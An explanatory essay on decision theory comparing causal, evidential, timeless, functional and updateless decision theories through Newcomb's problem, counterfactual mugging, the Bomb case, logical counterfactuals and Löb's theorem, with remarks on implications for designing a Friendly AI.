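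But a causal decision theorist can propose a different test, in which some force unknown to the predictor presses the "one box" button for an agent who was going to take both. That agent will find the box empty, as CDT predicts. Yudkowsky describes this test himself and concedes that no experiment can show what would have happened if an agent had decided differently. The two tests address different questions, and the two sides disagree about which one someone making a choice should ask.

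Yudkowsky also argues that CDT requires agents to imagine something they can see is impossible. When Andy considers taking one box while his copy takes two, he imagines one computation giving two different answers, like two calculators showing different results for 123 × 456. A TDT agent also imagines impossible things, since its computation has only one real output, but it does not yet know which outputs are impossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that CDT has this problem. He argues that imagining taking one box means imagining that your decision procedure tells you to take one box, and that most versions of CDT involve no impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when the agent knows that the predictor is running an exact copy of it.

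Yudkowsky also argues that an agent should reason about its own choice the way it reasons about other people's. Suppose Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand games. When he sees another player take one box, he confidently infers that it contains a million dollars, but on his own turn he decides as if his choice had no connection with the contents. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case. Bob could answer that predicting someone's choice and making one are different tasks, and that a TDT agent also picks out one node to set by its own decision.

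Finally, Yudkowsky argues that agents who imagine alternatives in this way win, meaning they get more of what they want. In a variation on Newcomb's problem, there is a 10% chance that the predictor will wait to see the agent's choice before filling box B. A CDT agent that doesn't know whether the predictor will wait takes only box B, because a 10% chance of causing a million dollars to appear is worth more than a certain thousand, and so it gets the million every time.

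Suppose that before the predictor moves, a friend offers to tell the agent whether the predictor will wait. Nine times out of ten the answer will be no, and the agent will take both boxes and get $1,000. With this information, its average winnings are 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900, so it should be willing to pay up to $899,100 not to hear the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that paying to avoid a true and relevant fact is a terrible sign in a decision theory. A causal decision theorist might reply that knowledge can harm anyone whose opponent can predict how they will use it.

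### What was missing from TDT

The 2010 paper contains the diagrams and the central procedure, but not the complete algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones the formal version because he wants to add steps related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that an option still look best once you assume you will choose it. He also doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to unknown mathematical results, and suggests asking a human mathematician for now.

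*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had already listed some gaps in the theory. Yudkowsky had no general method for drawing the graph when one computation depends on another, when two computations are only loosely correlated, or when one program reasons about another without simulating it. He still estimated that the theory, properly set up, would solve 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature. He also pointed out that standard CDT takes its probabilities for "what would happen if" as given, so TDT at least explained more than CDT did.

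These gaps matter for Friendly AI because an AI would have to work out the diagram for itself, whereas a person reading about Newcomb's problem can see where the arrows should go. A proof about the AI's behaviour would have to cover how it worked out the diagram.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in 2017 as the successor to TDT. An FDT agent still chooses as if setting the output of its own reasoning, but they now describe that reasoning as a fixed mathematical function, which takes the agent's situation as input and gives an action as output. In Topper's notation, the agent chooses the action a that maximises this sum:

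Σ P(o | x, do(FDT(x) = a)) · U(o)

Here o is an outcome, U(o) is its utility, x is everything the agent knows about its situation, and FDT(x) is the output of the agent's decision function in that situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between a function and whatever computes it "subjunctive dependence". They illustrate it with a scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator displays. Her notes depend on the output because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. A calculator in Tokyo may happen to be the same shade of pink as the one in Paris, but it would still be pink if the Paris calculator were green. An FDT agent imagines changes only in things that depend on its decision function as the scribe's notes depend on the calculator.

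Functional decision theory (FDT) is more general than TDT and in some ways less specific. Yudkowsky and Soares don't require any particular method for finding the dependencies, and Topper says the biggest open problem in FDT is the lack of a way to detect them from raw data. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy, as it does under updateless decision theory (UDT). A TDT agent chooses a single act after taking account of what it has observed, so it refuses to pay in a problem called counterfactual mugging.

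Some of FDT's recommendations are hard to accept. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million dollars in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand dollars in the other box on seeing both full. CDT and EDT agents who see two full boxes take both. An FDT agent leaves the thousand, even though it can see that the million is already in box B.

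Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert. She can detect lies 99% of the time, and she will take you to the city only if she believes your promise to pay her $1,000 when you arrive. Many people think you should pay, even though you are safe by then. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure, so people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the problems are described.

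### Schwarz's critique

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks that FDT gives absurd advice, that its supposed advantage depends on how one measures success, and that its central supposition is too vague.

Schwarz illustrates what he considers absurd advice with a blackmailer who can ruin you but will go away for a single payment of $1. You will never face such a choice again, so refusing cannot protect your reputation. An FDT agent still refuses, because a predictable refuser would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this is irrelevant, because you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

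One reader replied under the post that FDT agents hardly ever end up in this position, and putting numbers on the case strengthens the reply. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly approaches fewer than one refuser in a million. If mistakes are more common, an FDT agent pays the dollar. FDT's advice is therefore absurd only in a situation that its agents will almost never face, though the rare agent who does face it is still ruined.

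Another of Schwarz's cases is harder for FDT. You are deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make you miserable. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and you end up miserable, while a CDT agent in your position stays childless and lives a better life. The same reader answered that FDT makes an agent more likely to exist, which this agent values. Schwarz said he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

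The two sides measure success differently. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, partly because they face less blackmail, but he would compare how well agents do once they are in a given situation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes an objective measure based on what would happen if every agent in a population had to follow the same theory. On this measure, a new rule called "personal decision theory" is optimal under certain assumptions. The measure makes the comparison more precise, but it will not persuade someone who, like Schwarz, doubts that a population's average success is the right test.

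Schwarz also suggests that designers could get many of the same benefits by changing what a CDT agent wants. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A clone who cares equally about both sentences will want to minimise the total. If her twin stays silent, silence gives a total of two years and confessing gives ten. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years either way, so silence is never worse, even by CDT's reasoning. Similarly, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would not pay a blackmailer.

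This might be a sensible way to build some machines, but it is less suitable for a Friendly AI, whose utility function is supposed to represent what is good for people. Adding pride to it in order to deter blackmailers would give the AI a goal its designers do not share, which it would also act on in other situations. Schwarz's altered agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He considers such situations too rare to matter, but they may be less rare for software that others can copy.

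An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to work out the consequences. They acknowledge that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is at least possible.

### Which function is the agent computing?

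In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection, that there is no fact about which function a physical process computes. Suppose the calculator on Venus displays its digits in reverse order, so that 56,088 appears as 88065. One could say that it computes a different function from the calculator on Mars, or that it computes the same function in a different notation. Its circuits are the same under either description. If an FDT agent's choice depends on who else is computing its function, the right choice seems to depend on an arbitrary decision about how to describe physical processes.

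The best reply is that the agent doesn't need to settle this. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations ultimately are, and say they refer to a shared function only to simplify the explanation. One could instead say that the two decision-makers depend on each other. Whichever description you prefer, once you know that the display on Venus reverses its digits, you can work out exactly what it will show from the display on Mars. An agent can reason the same way about an opponent whose "cooperate" button has a different label.

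This works well when one output determines the other exactly, but less well when two agents only partly resemble each other. If an agent describes its function in full detail, almost no other agent computes it, but many do if the description is as loose as "choose whatever has the highest expected utility". In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an imperfect copy, the detailed description could put the chance of a match below 75% and lead the agent to defect, while the loose one could put it above 75% and lead the agent to cooperate.

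## What does updateless decision theory change?

Agents that follow CDT, EDT or TDT update their beliefs before they choose. They drop the possibilities that their observations rule out, then pick whatever looks best given the rest. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't update first. It picks the response that has the highest expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything. It usually does what an updating agent would do, but the two can differ when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it would have observed something else.

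### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. The predictor Omega, which never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, when Omega tells it that the coin came up heads and asks for the money. It will never meet Omega again. (This is Dai's version. Nesov had the agent pay on tails.)

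Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen heads and updated, the $10,000 has a probability of zero, and the agent can only lose $100 or keep it. A CDT agent refuses because paying causes no benefit. An EDT agent refuses because it already knows how the coin landed, so paying is not evidence of any benefit. A TDT agent also refuses if it takes the coin's result as given, although the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as undefined.

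An updating agent can still pay if it doubts that it is real. To make its prediction on tails, Omega might simulate the agent being asked for the money, and the agent may be unable to tell whether it is that simulation. If it gives this a probability of s and cares about its real counterpart's money, paying is worth $10,000 × s − $100 × (1 − s), which is positive whenever s is above about 1%. The LessWrong overview of UDT acknowledges that CDT and EDT agents that reason this way can agree with UDT. An agent that is sure it is real still refuses to pay.

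One reader of Nesov's post gave a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two $100 tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and one of the two must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Many people would pay him. Other readers replied that you have a long friendship with Bob to protect and may want similar favours from him, and that neither reason applies to Omega. The lottery prize also doesn't depend on whether you would have repaid Bob after a loss, as it does with Omega. So the example makes paying for a lost gamble look more natural, but it doesn't settle whether to pay Omega.

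### Dai's design

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of data, X, which contains all its memories and sensory input. It has to return a string Y, which is its decision. The design works like this:

1. The programmers give S a list of programs that represent the ways the world might be. Some of these world-programs run S as a part of themselves, just as the real world contains the AI.
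2. They also give S a utility function over "execution histories", which are complete records of how the programs run.
3. When S receives X, it goes through the possible outputs. For each Y, it works out how the world-programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It usually can't trace every consequence, so it relies on a module that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" for the probabilities.
4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

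S never uses X to work out which world-program is real. If a program neither calls S with input X nor otherwise depends on the output, it runs the same way whatever S returns, so S can ignore it. A program that does depend on the output keeps its full prior weight, even if X shows that the agent isn't in it.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that can run with heads or with tails. The AI starts with $100 and gives each run a weight of one half. Its final balance is:

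| | S pays on heads | S refuses on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Run with heads | $0 | $100 |
| Run with tails | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | $5,050 | $100 |

If the coin lands tails, nobody asks the AI for money, but Omega's prediction depends on what S returns when its input is "heads". So when S receives that input, it still takes the $10,000 into account, and it pays. Omega's predictions need not be very accurate. If they are right with probability r, paying gains an average of $5,000 × (2r − 1) from the tails side and costs an average of $50 from the heads side, so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%.

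The design doesn't need the kind of causal graph a TDT agent uses. It treats copies, simulations and predictions alike, as parts of a program whose behaviour depends on what S returns. But this moves much of the difficulty into the mathematical intuition module, which Dai assumed was available. Dai also left open how to translate people's preferences about the physical world into a utility function over programs, and treated expected utility as a placeholder until someone found the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Dai meant the list of programs to be very long, and suggested that, by default, the AI should have preferences over all mathematical structures, since one cannot rule out that they all physically exist.

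### Learning without updating

Dai uses an urn example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the AI gives a probability p that the ball will be red. It scores log₂(p) if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white, so its score is never above zero, and confident mistakes lower it the most. The AI's goal is to maximize its average score over all possible orders of the draws.

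The AI's answer after two red balls affects its score only in the runs that begin with two reds. In those runs, three of the eight remaining balls are red, so the answer with the best average score is 3/8. An agent that had updated on the two draws would give the same answer. In Dai's sample run, the AI finishes with a score of about −7.98. If it had ignored the draws and always answered 1/2, it would have scored −10.

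Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport give a general account of when the two methods agree. An agent's expected utility is a sum with one term for each thing it might observe:

E(u | response) = Σ P(o | response) × E(u | response, o)

Here u is utility and o is a possible observation. If the agent's response to an observation changes only the term for that observation, the response that maximises the sum also maximises that term, which is what an updating agent maximises. This is true of the urn. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, paying on heads makes the heads outcome $100 worse and the tails outcome $10,000 better.

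### One response or a whole policy

Dai's 2009 design, which people now call UDT 1.0, chooses the best output for the input it has received. In 2010, Dai found that this could fail and proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes both versions as formulas. Let E be a set of execution histories, one for each world-program, and let M be the mathematical intuition module, which supplies a probability for E. The sums run over every possible E:

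- UDT 1.0: on input X, return the output Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).
- UDT 1.1: find the policy f that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E). On input X, return f(X).

In UDT 1.0, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if the agent returns Y on input X. In UDT 1.1, M(f, E) is the probability that they run this way if the agent follows the policy f for every input.

Demski and two coauthors illustrate the difference with two buttons. An agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

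Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent assigns probability g to pressing green on its other turn. Pressing green has an expected value of $10 × g, and pressing red has an expected value of $5 × (1 − g), so green is better only if g is above one third. If the agent's prior puts g below one third, it presses red on both turns for the same reason and gets $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four policies for the two turns. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and the two mixed policies pay nothing, so it presses green both times.

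This happens only if the two turns look different. If the experimenter did not say which turn it was, both presses would be responses to the same input, and the UDT 1.0 agent would choose green. When the inputs differ, the agent chooses its response to one and predicts its response to the other. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing its whole policy at once, but the number of policies grows quickly. With two buttons, two possible observations give four policies, and twenty give more than a million. Demski and his coauthors think that nobody could feasibly build a powerful agent that worked out its whole policy in one computation.

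### When the agent should use its evidence

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows that even a UDT 1.1 agent sometimes uses what it has learned about the coin. In the version that Demski et al. use, Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The coin is biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses.

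Suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same demonstrations. Let h be the probability of heads given the demonstrations. Paying costs $10 × h on average and brings in $100 × (1 − h), so the agent should pay only if h is less than 10/11. It should therefore pay after seeing eight heads in eight tosses, when h is 9/10, but refuse after seeing ten heads in ten tosses, when h is 11/12.

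Now suppose that Omega instead considers every set of demonstrations the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Being willing to pay after one set of demonstrations then raises the agent's chance of getting the $100 whenever the coin lands tails, even if it has seen quite different demonstrations. Averaged over all the possible biases, the probability of tails is one half. Paying after a given set therefore gains the agent $50 and loses it at most $10, with both amounts multiplied by the probability of seeing that set. The agent should always pay, even after a long run of heads.

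A UDT agent uses its evidence about the coin when Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account, and otherwise acts as if it had never seen the evidence. To do this, the agent needs to know what Omega considers. Someone posing the problem can stipulate this, but a real agent would have to find it out.

### Two ways in which the theories differ

Whether an agent updates is a separate matter from how it works out what would follow from its choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, classify decision theories on both counts. A theory can be evidential, causal or functional, as EDT, CDT and FDT are. Each kind can be "updateful", which means choosing an act given what the agent has observed, or "updateless", which means choosing a policy without taking the observations as given. This makes six theories:

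| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateful and updateless theories recommend different choices in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes both boxes when it sees that both are full can expect about $11,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the thousand when it sees the million can expect $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing a policy is not enough to get this result, because an agent that still takes it as given that the million is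 there will choose a policy of taking both boxes.

Updating makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, since neither player observes anything before choosing. The result depends on how the agent thinks its choice is connected to the copy's. An updateless CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction was physically based on its policy, but it defects against a copy because its policy does not physically affect the copy's. It pays in the retro blackmail case for the same reason.

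UDT itself is harder to classify. The LessWrong overview places it closer to EDT, because Dai's agent considers what to expect given that it returns a certain output. MacDermott and colleagues agree that Dai intended an evidential theory, but prefer to class UDT with FDT because it seems to give the same answer as FDT, rather than updateless EDT, on the smoking-lesion problem. They also think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because its probabilities can in principle be estimated by observing similar agents, whereas nobody knows how to measure what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output.

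### The Bomb case

An updateless agent will sometimes choose an option that it can see is worse. In counterfactual mugging, this costs it $100. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case where the loss is much worse. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing in it if she predicted Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, she tells you that she predicted Right and that the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

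CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and live. An FDT agent takes the bomb, and so would a UDT agent. Under the prior, an agent whose policy is to take Left even if it sees a bomb there will almost certainly find that box empty and save $100. The chance that it burns to death is 1 in 10²⁴, so Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶.

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring you, you should take the act that brings you the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it, and he considers the advice to take Left worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

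Defenders of FDT mostly reply that the case includes only the single failure and leaves out all the successes. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) repeats one reader's comparison with a plane crash, where it would be unfair to call the passengers foolish because boarding was reasonable given what they knew. But the passengers have no choice left by the time the plane fails, whereas the agent in MacAskill's story can still pay $100 and walk away. The comparison helps FDT only if one already accepts judging the policy rather than the individual choice.

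In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski argues for judging the policy. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should explain how agents come to be in it. MacAskill's story gives the predictor a known error rate, which implies probabilities for the other ways things might have gone, and Demski thinks an agent's choice should be scored across all of them. By that measure, taking Left is optimal.

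MacAskill had anticipated this standard and thought it gave silly results. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both, you prefer hummus. The prior favours avocado, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that, even by the prior, "choose whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "always choose avocado". This works for the same reason that the AI learns from the urn. What you choose on finding that you like hummus doesn't affect the cases where you like avocado, whereas in the Bomb case, what you do on seeing the bomb affects whether the predictor leaves one.

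Other readers disagreed about whether the situation in the story has to be real. One defender of UDT argued that an agent can't conclude that something is happening just because it seems to observe it. A predictor can work out how the agent would respond to a bomb that never exists, and that response is part of the agent's policy whether or not the bomb is real. Another reader answered that whatever is happening to you is real by definition. The defender's point is strongest when the predictor never errs, because an agent that would take Left could then never find a bomb there. But MacAskill's predictor does err, and he asks about an agent whose choice she predicted wrongly.

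The story is also ambiguous about what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, the prediction didn't depend on how you respond to a bomb, and a UDT agent takes Right. If it saw a bomb, a selfish person might think, "If I'm the simulation, my choice won't hurt me, and if I'm real, Left will kill me, so I should take Right." A UDT agent can't reason like this, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". This may be a defect in UDT as a theory for humans, who seem to care about themselves in this way, but it is less of a problem for an AI whose designers have no reason to make it favour itself over its copies.

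### Is it rational to take the bomb?

The answer depends on what a theory of rationality is meant to assess. MacAskill separates a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act correct, from a decision procedure, which is the method someone follows. In chess, a player wins by giving checkmate, but plays better by using rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces than by thinking only about checkmate. He reads CDT and EDT as criteria for acts and FDT mainly as a claim about the best procedure, in which case the theories are not really rivals.

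He suggests assessing everything, including acts and characters, by its causal effects, an approach he calls global causal decision theory. One can then say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act, but that it is better to be the kind of person who cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares want a single theory that covers both, so that the best kind of agent also acts rationally.

Examples like the Bomb case are unlikely to settle this. Schwarz, who rejects FDT's advice about blackmail, admits in *On Functional Decision Theory* that neither he nor the theory's defenders can prove their judgement from neutral premises. If rationality concerns the agent's present choice, given everything it knows, then MacAskill's objection succeeds and UDT is a theory of something else, such as which policy to adopt in advance.

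### Should designers build an AI this way?

Unlike the person facing the bomb, designers choose how the machine will respond before it has observed anything, so they have good reason to compare whole policies. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an AI that imagines its creator, given unlimited time and computing power, writing a table of the best output for every possible input. When the AI receives an input, it returns the entry it thinks the creator would have written. Someone who thinks it irrational to take the bomb could still build a machine that would take it, just as someone might buy a lottery ticket that will probably lose.

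MacAskill thinks that what we should code into an AI would be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it depends on the AI's surroundings and available computing power. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that a real machine would have to approximate, but does not count this against the theory being approximated. The dependence on surroundings is still a serious difficulty for an updateless agent, because its view of them comes from its prior.

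A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second predictor, No-mega, to show this. No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an AI's prior probability is 40% for meeting No-mega and 60% for meeting Omega. A policy of refusing Omega is worth 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000, and a policy of paying is worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970. The AI therefore refuses, even after it has met Omega and knows that No-mega will never come. It would pay if its prior probability of meeting No-mega were less than about 33%.

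If 40% was a sensible estimate, the AI has just been unlucky. But if the designers picked the number carelessly, an updateless AI can't correct it by noticing which predictor turned up, as an updating AI would. Designers therefore have to be confident in the prior if they build an AI to follow it this closely.

UDT also changes how an agent handles threats. In an example from the LessWrong overview, Alice says she will beat Bob up if he steals from her. If he steals anyway, carrying out the threat only leaves her even worse off, so a CDT agent in her place wouldn't do it. A UDT agent would carry it out if being known to do so kept thefts rare enough. People who want a Friendly AI might welcome a machine that can't be blackmailed but still be uneasy about one that harms itself to punish people because the policy looked good in advance.

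### Would an AI commit itself to it?

Agents that follow CDT or EDT can see the value of paying Omega if someone asks them early enough. According to the LessWrong overview, how early depends on the theory. Suppose Omega scans the agent, tosses the coin and then announces the result. A CDT agent will commit to paying only before the scan, as in Newcomb's problem. After the scan it refuses, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin landed. An EDT agent will normally commit at any time until it learns the result, because it regards its own decision as evidence of what Omega's simulation does. Once it knows the coin came up heads, it also refuses.

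In Nesov's story, the agent hears of the game too late to commit itself to this particular deal. It could have made a more general commitment earlier, to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to if it had thought of the situation in time. A UDT agent behaves as if it had made all such commitments, without having to think of them one by one.

However, an AI that began with CDT and made this general commitment would only become son of CDT, and would still refuse an Omega that had scanned it before the commitment. An AI that began with EDT could accept deals based on older scans, but it would still take as given whatever it had learned before it made the commitment. If designers want an AI to choose by the beliefs it held before any observation, they have to build it that way from the start.

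## What does it mean to suppose that an algorithm gives a different output?

A UDT agent compares what would follow from each output its algorithm might give. But a deterministic program gives only one output for a given input. If the program returns "refuse", supposing that it returns "pay" is a contradiction. To compare the two, the agent needs a logical counterfactual, which is an account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Nobody has found a satisfactory general way to construct one.

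Ordinary counterfactuals are easier. The sun hasn't gone out, but it logically could, and we can use physics to estimate what would happen next. Logic doesn't help in this way when the supposition contradicts itself. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If a program never returns "pay", then "if it returns 'pay', it will gain a million dollars" is true, and so is "if it returns 'pay', it will lose a million dollars". Logicians call the rule that anything follows from a contradiction the principle of explosion.

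Conditional probabilities don't help either. If an agent is certain it won't choose an act, the probability of any outcome given that act is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An agent that knows its own code may well be certain of its choice.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) attributes the difficulty to the agent being part of the world it is trying to change. A person playing a video game is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, so every sequence of presses has a definite result. A robot acting in the world has no such function to try different choices on, because its choice is itself a fact about the world.

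### Drawing a graph

A TDT agent needs a diagram with a node for its computation and arrows to everything that depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI might have to construct this diagram from a description of the world in terms of molecules. It would need to recognise another machine running its algorithm even if the two programs were in different languages or someone had deliberately scrambled one of them.

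Near-copies are even harder to handle. If an opponent copies the agent's choice 80% of the time, its program refers to the agent's algorithm, so it is clear where to draw an arrow. But another opponent might use a rough model of the agent without referring to the agent's algorithm. Setting the node requires specifying how every such program would change, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general way to do this.

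CDT has a milder version of the problem. It needs a single node for the agent's act, although a real act comes from many transistors, which may overheat if the agent thinks for too long. But CDT doesn't also have to separate algorithms from the machines that run them.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that needs no graph. They model the agent as a program, A(), that computes a policy, and the whole environment as a program, E(), that computes an outcome. The agent doesn't have to find its copies beforehand, because any proof about what E() returns must cover every copy of A() inside E().

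The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. Given a list of outcomes from best to worst and a list of policies, proof-based UDT works like this:

1. Start with the best outcome, o.
2. Go through the policies in order. For each policy π, check whether PA proves "if A() = π, then E() = o". If it does, return π and stop.
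3. If no policy passes, move to the next-best outcome and go through the policies again.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

In retro blackmail, where the researcher predicts the AI's response from its original code, the possible outcomes in millions of dollars are 0 if there is no blackmail, −100 if the AI pays and −150 if it refuses after the virus is out. Soares and Fallenstein leave out the AI's chance to rewrite itself, so the policies are simply Pay and Refuse. The search then goes as follows:

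- **Outcome 0, Pay:** If A() pays, the researcher's model of it pays too, so the researcher releases the virus and the AI loses 100. The search finds no proof that paying leads to 0.
- **Outcome 0, Refuse:** If A() refuses, so does the model, and the researcher does not release the virus. PA can prove this, so the algorithm returns Refuse.

The search never reaches −100 or −150. Unlike an updateless CDT agent, the algorithm accounts for the link between the model's choice and the AI's own, because both come from A().

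The algorithm is not a practical program because a search for a proof may never end. It therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they wanted to define the best policy. They were more concerned that the algorithm needs a proof of a definite outcome, so it is poorly suited to a world that involves chance.

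### An agent that always answers "Low"

The algorithm can also go wrong when it has all the proofs it needs. Suppose it has to find the best policy for a program that always returns Low. The environment returns 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, so the best policy is High. But PA can easily prove that the program never returns Med. It can then prove "if A() = Med, then E() = 3" by explosion. If Med comes before High on the list of policies, the algorithm returns Med. If High comes first, the algorithm returns High, but it would have done so even if the environment returned 0 for High.

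The AI in retro blackmail doesn't pay either, so "if A() = Pay, then E() = 0" is also true. The algorithm gets the right answer only because PA can't prove this statement. If Pay is first on the list, PA can't confirm that the AI refuses without showing that the statement has no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that PA can't prove this one would also show that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a system like PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

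Soares and Fallenstein, drawing on work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argue that the algorithm is reliable whenever it is choosing for itself. Suppose PA could prove that the agent won't choose a certain policy. PA could then also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. Since the search starts with the best outcome, it would return either this policy, which contradicts the proof, or an earlier one that also provably leads to the best outcome. If PA is consistent, the search must return the earlier policy, so the agent still gets the best outcome.

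This argument doesn't cover the program that always returns Low, because that program doesn't run the search. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it would mean for such a program to "choose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent.

### Löb's theorem

Agents that search for proofs in a less careful way can mislead themselves because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect a reliable proof system to be able to prove, for any statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true. Löb showed that it can do this only if it can already prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

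□(□P → P) → □P

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then P is true." Suppose the system has already proved that if P is provable, then P is true. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. S and "S is provable" together imply P, so P is provable.
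3. If P is provable, then P is true, as the system has already proved.
4. So if S is provable, P is true. This is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, P is true, and the system has proved P.

The argument needs only a few basic rules about provability, which many formal models of knowledge and belief also satisfy. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

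### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant give it a program that spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the program finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. The environment pays whatever the agent takes.

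It seems that no such proof should exist, so the agent should take the $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". Then:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof and take $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the environment pays $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take $10 and an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
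3. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
4. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

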